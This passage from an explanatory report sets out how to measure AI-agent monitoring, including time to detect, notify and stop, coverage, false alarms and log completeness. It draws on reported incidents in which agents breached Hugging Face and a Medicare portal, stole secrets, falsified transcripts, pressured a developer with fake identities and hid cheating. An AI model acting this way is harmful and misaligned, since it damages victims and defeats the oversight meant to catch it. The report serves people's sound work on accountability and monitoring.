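OpenAI's time to detect the breach at Hugging Face was therefore about nine days. Its time to notify was less than a day, but Hugging Face already knew about the breach. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, places its own detection "earlier this week", or roughly two to five days after the breach began. At that point, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent system had attacked it, but not whose system it was.

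The time to detect depends on which event it is measured from. OpenAI took eleven and a half days to notice anything after the agents reached the internet. But earlier agents had reached the internet on 26 May, and an internal team saw some of this activity around that time. The alarm of 27 June also came within 28 hours of the agents taking over the internal server, so OpenAI could have reported a time to detect of about a day for the takeover, although the agents kept their access for another week.

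Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on warning signs. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise how significant the agents' messages to each other were. A short time to detect a breach is of little use if the person who knows of it can't stop it or doesn't see why it matters.

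### The Medicare portal

The Australian case began before the attack on Hugging Face but became public later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents that the government tabled in parliament in November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent read public and non-public files and wrote a small test file on the server.

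The damage was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The delays were much longer than in the Hugging Face case.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, it e-mailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Agency staff noticed the e-mail almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the e-mail arrived.

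| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Start of breach until OpenAI knew (time to detect) | About 9 days | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI's knowledge until its notice (time to notify) | Less than a day | At least 29 days |
| Start of breach until the victim knew | About 2 to 5 days | 84 days |

According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*, OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching the records of billions of past runs, in a review it started partly because of the attack on Hugging Face. No alarm had alerted OpenAI to the breach, so it might still be unknown without that attack.

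Average time to detect always leaves out breaches that nobody finds. If a supplier has four breaches, finds three of them after an hour each and never finds the fourth, its average is one hour. A buyer should therefore also ask how many breaches the supplier found through an alarm, how many through a later search, and how many because the victim complained.

The time to notify also needs a precise end point. OpenAI could measure it to when it sent the e-mail, while Services Australia could measure it to when somebody read it. The pharmacy chain could avoid this dispute by requiring in its contract that the supplier reach a named person by telephone.

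### What else to record

Coverage is the share of the agents' activity that a monitor examines. Before the July attack, OpenAI already monitored its models' written reasoning, the text a model writes to work through a task before it acts. But OpenAI says it had concentrated this monitoring on internal programming work rather than on research tests, where the attack began.

A high coverage figure can hide such a gap. Suppose the pharmacy chain's monitor examines 90% of what its agents do and recognises 95% of the violations in that part. If violations are equally common everywhere, the monitor catches 85.5% of them. If half of them happen in the unexamined 10%, it catches only 47.5%.

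The share of real violations caught is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of them. Evaluators can estimate it by having two groups search the same records independently. Suppose the monitor finds 40 violations and outside reviewers find 30, including 20 that the monitor also found. The monitor then caught two thirds of the reviewers' cases, which suggests about 60 violations in all. If both groups look for the same warning signs, they will miss the same cases, and the estimated share will be too high.

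Outsiders have found cases that OpenAI had not disclosed. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* reports, citing Reuters, that six groups of investigators found more than ten further websites where the agents had exchanged messages. In one case, moderators of a German wiki began deleting the agents' pages in June. Fortune (2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI viewed the wiki. The researchers concluded that OpenAI's staff probably knew about the activity. If so, OpenAI failed to disclose it but did not necessarily fail to detect it.

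The false alarm rate matters for agents, as it does for drones, because real violations are rare. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that in July Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own security test runs and found three in which a model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of runs would have produced about 1,400 false alarms, compared with three real violations.

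The time to stop an agent runs from the alarm to the moment the agent can no longer act. On 19 July, five and a half hours passed before OpenAI's staff began to stop the test. Meanwhile, the agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from the company's own store. They also solved the test's task three minutes before the shutdown began.

OpenAI has since set a goal of alerting staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something worrying. For the most serious alarms, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In the July breach, the agents shared the first stolen Hugging Face passwords with each other after 26 minutes, so a response that took an hour would have been too late to prevent that. But they took eleven and a half hours to start running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and a response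 within an hour would have come well before then.

A monitor also needs complete logs. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only in a few places each and on a small scale. OpenAI states that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. The two findings may refer to different records. To measure completeness, an operator needs a second record that the agent can't write to. The pharmacy chain, for example, could compare its refund agent's log with its bank statement. If the bank statement lists 1,000 refunds and the log lists 994 of them, the log is 99.4% complete, but the chain should first investigate the six missing refunds.

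Refusals may be a useful early warning. The July test had 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI had never seen a model solve. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that the agents discussed with each other. The Medicare agent had also met refusals before it broke in. A monitor could count how often a system refuses an agent and alert somebody if the agent keeps trying.

### Actions outside the agent's authority

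The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the country's cyber security agency, describes a much smaller case from everyday use, in which an AI assistant booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The user had asked for a booking but had not approved either step.

A buyer would want to know the share of runs in which an agent does something its owner has not authorised. In tests by the UK's AISI, this share was about 8%. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI carried out 122 runs in which seven models were supposed to attack simulated company networks. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread over 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a real software developer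 into accepting malicious code, but the developer refused.

Ten of the 122 runs, or 8.2%, contained a violation, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.5% to 14.4%. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 gives 15.6%, which overstates the share of runs with a violation because some runs contained several.

The true uncertainty is larger than the interval indicates, because the calculation assumes independent runs and Help Net Security reports that one agent left instructions and account details that later agents found and used. The figure also combines very different models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, while the other five models took none. If AISI divided the runs equally, each model had about 17 runs, and a model with no violations in 17 runs could still have a true violation rate of up to 16%.

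The count also depends on which actions the testers consider out of bounds. AISI meant to authorise attacks on the simulated networks only. OpenAI points out that the agents had internet access but no explicit instructions on how they could use it. AISI also names this as a possible cause. Trying to deceive a stranger is clearly out of bounds, but opening an account with an internet service is less clearly so. The chain would need a written list of permitted actions before it could count violations by its refund agent.

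The 8.2% comes from a test whose conditions AISI's *Incident Report* calls "deliberately permissive", so it is not an estimate for products on the market. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had disabled some safety filters. The task was also to carry out an attack, which few customers ask for. In preliminary experiments after the July incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into systems outside the task could be less than a hundredth as strong when the models ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. A hundredth of 8.2% is 0.082%, and a tester would need more than 3,600 runs without a violation to show a rate that low.

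Anthropic had three incidents in 141,006 runs, a rate of 0.002%, which is almost 4,000 times lower than AISI's. The difference doesn't measure how much better Anthropic's agents behaved, because their environment was supposed to be sealed and most of them presumably had no opportunity to reach a real organisation. A rate of unauthorised actions is informative only if the supplier also states in how many runs the agent had an opportunity to take one.

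### Three tests of the same model

In September, AISI reported on tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer model. AISI had switched off OpenAI's filters for Astra and ran the tests in a full simulation where no real person could be harmed. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the share of runs in which the model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, tampering with software that others would install.

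OpenAI's own test gave the opposite ranking. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* compares the results of OpenAI's test with those of outside evaluators. Socket sells protection against supply-chain attacks, so it has an interest in the subject. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports a third figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, from AISI's earlier study of cheating in security tests.

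| Test | What it counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI, published in July | Attempting an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach the goal | 12.6% | – |
| AISI, published in September | Completing an unrequested supply-chain attack in a simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

A buyer who saw only OpenAI's test would conclude that Astra stays within its authority and Sol often doesn't, but AISI's September figures suggest that Astra is more than four times as likely as Sol to do serious harm outside its task. Both findings can be true because the tests used different tasks and counted different things.

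Ability may explain part of the reversal. Suppose both models attempt a supply-chain attack in 30% of runs, but Sol succeeds in a fifth of its attempts and Astra in nearly all of them. Sol would then complete an attack in 6% of runs and Astra in almost 30%, although both are equally inclined to exceed their authority. A monitoring metric should therefore record how often an agent tries to exceed its authority separately from how often it succeeds.

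Asking agents what they did cannot replace monitoring them. In AISI's study of cheating, models often did not admit afterwards that they had cheated, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

### What operators and governments changed

OpenAI has said it wants to extend its monitoring of written reasoning to all work in which a model is connected to tools. It is also developing ways to halt every test of a certain type at once and to stop tests automatically if staff don't respond to an alarm. OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face.

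That claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence. OpenAI improved its searches after it knew what had happened, and it doesn't say how many false alarms the same monitor would have raised in the weeks before. A model's written reasoning is also a less dependable signal in the newest systems. OpenAI calls for audit methods that go beyond it.

AISI's security team noticed the July activity on the last day of testing and contained it within about an hour, but the time to detect may have been as long as three days. iTnews reports that AISI has searched about 40,000 older transcripts and is adding real-time monitoring and finer network access controls to future tests. Hugging Face has changed its alarms so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

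In Australia, the Medicare case led to a taskforce and a review of how agencies handle incidents involving AI. According to Information Age, it also strengthened the government's argument for an AI safety law in 2027. ASD points to its guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which warns that agents may find shortcuts that technically achieve a goal in ways nobody intended. The gym booking closely fits this description. The warning helps buyers decide what to watch for, but it doesn't give them a figure to demand from a supplier.

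### Who can check a developer's figures

The developer usually holds the logs, so outsiders can check its figures only with its help. In METR's investigation, for example, OpenAI gave the three investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited them back twice when they had questions or found the data incomplete. They spent six days on site in total.

The terms also allowed OpenAI to remove non-public information from the published report, although METR says that nothing important was removed without a note saying so. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were outside the agreed scope, so METR did not check the claim that the new monitoring would have caught the attack. There was so much data that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment, but it accepted computing credits and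 used about $400,000 worth. It also acknowledges that it made some decisions about the text partly to keep companies willing to invite investigators.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. These would examine which models and safeguards were involved, whether particular training had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's countermeasures address the cause. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

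Evaluators who already work inside a company could start sooner. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this arrangement for the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and committed Anthropic to it. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (2026). To verify a time to detect, embedded evaluators would need to see the raw logs and be able to publish a figure that the company dislikes. California's reporting duty on outside evaluators doesn't settle whether embedded evaluators can do either.

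Victims can check part of the record without the developer's permission. Hugging Face had its own log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. When OpenAI got in touch on 20 July, the two companies found the same stolen passwords and the same outside account in both investigations. Services Australia, by contrast, had noticed nothing in June and first had to confirm that the flaw OpenAI described in its e-mail existed.

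The pharmacy chain could also stage violations, just as it could stage attacks on its drones. If the supplier's management agreed, the refund agent would attempt a forbidden payment in a test account, and the chain would record when the supplier stopped the attempt and when it phoned the chain.
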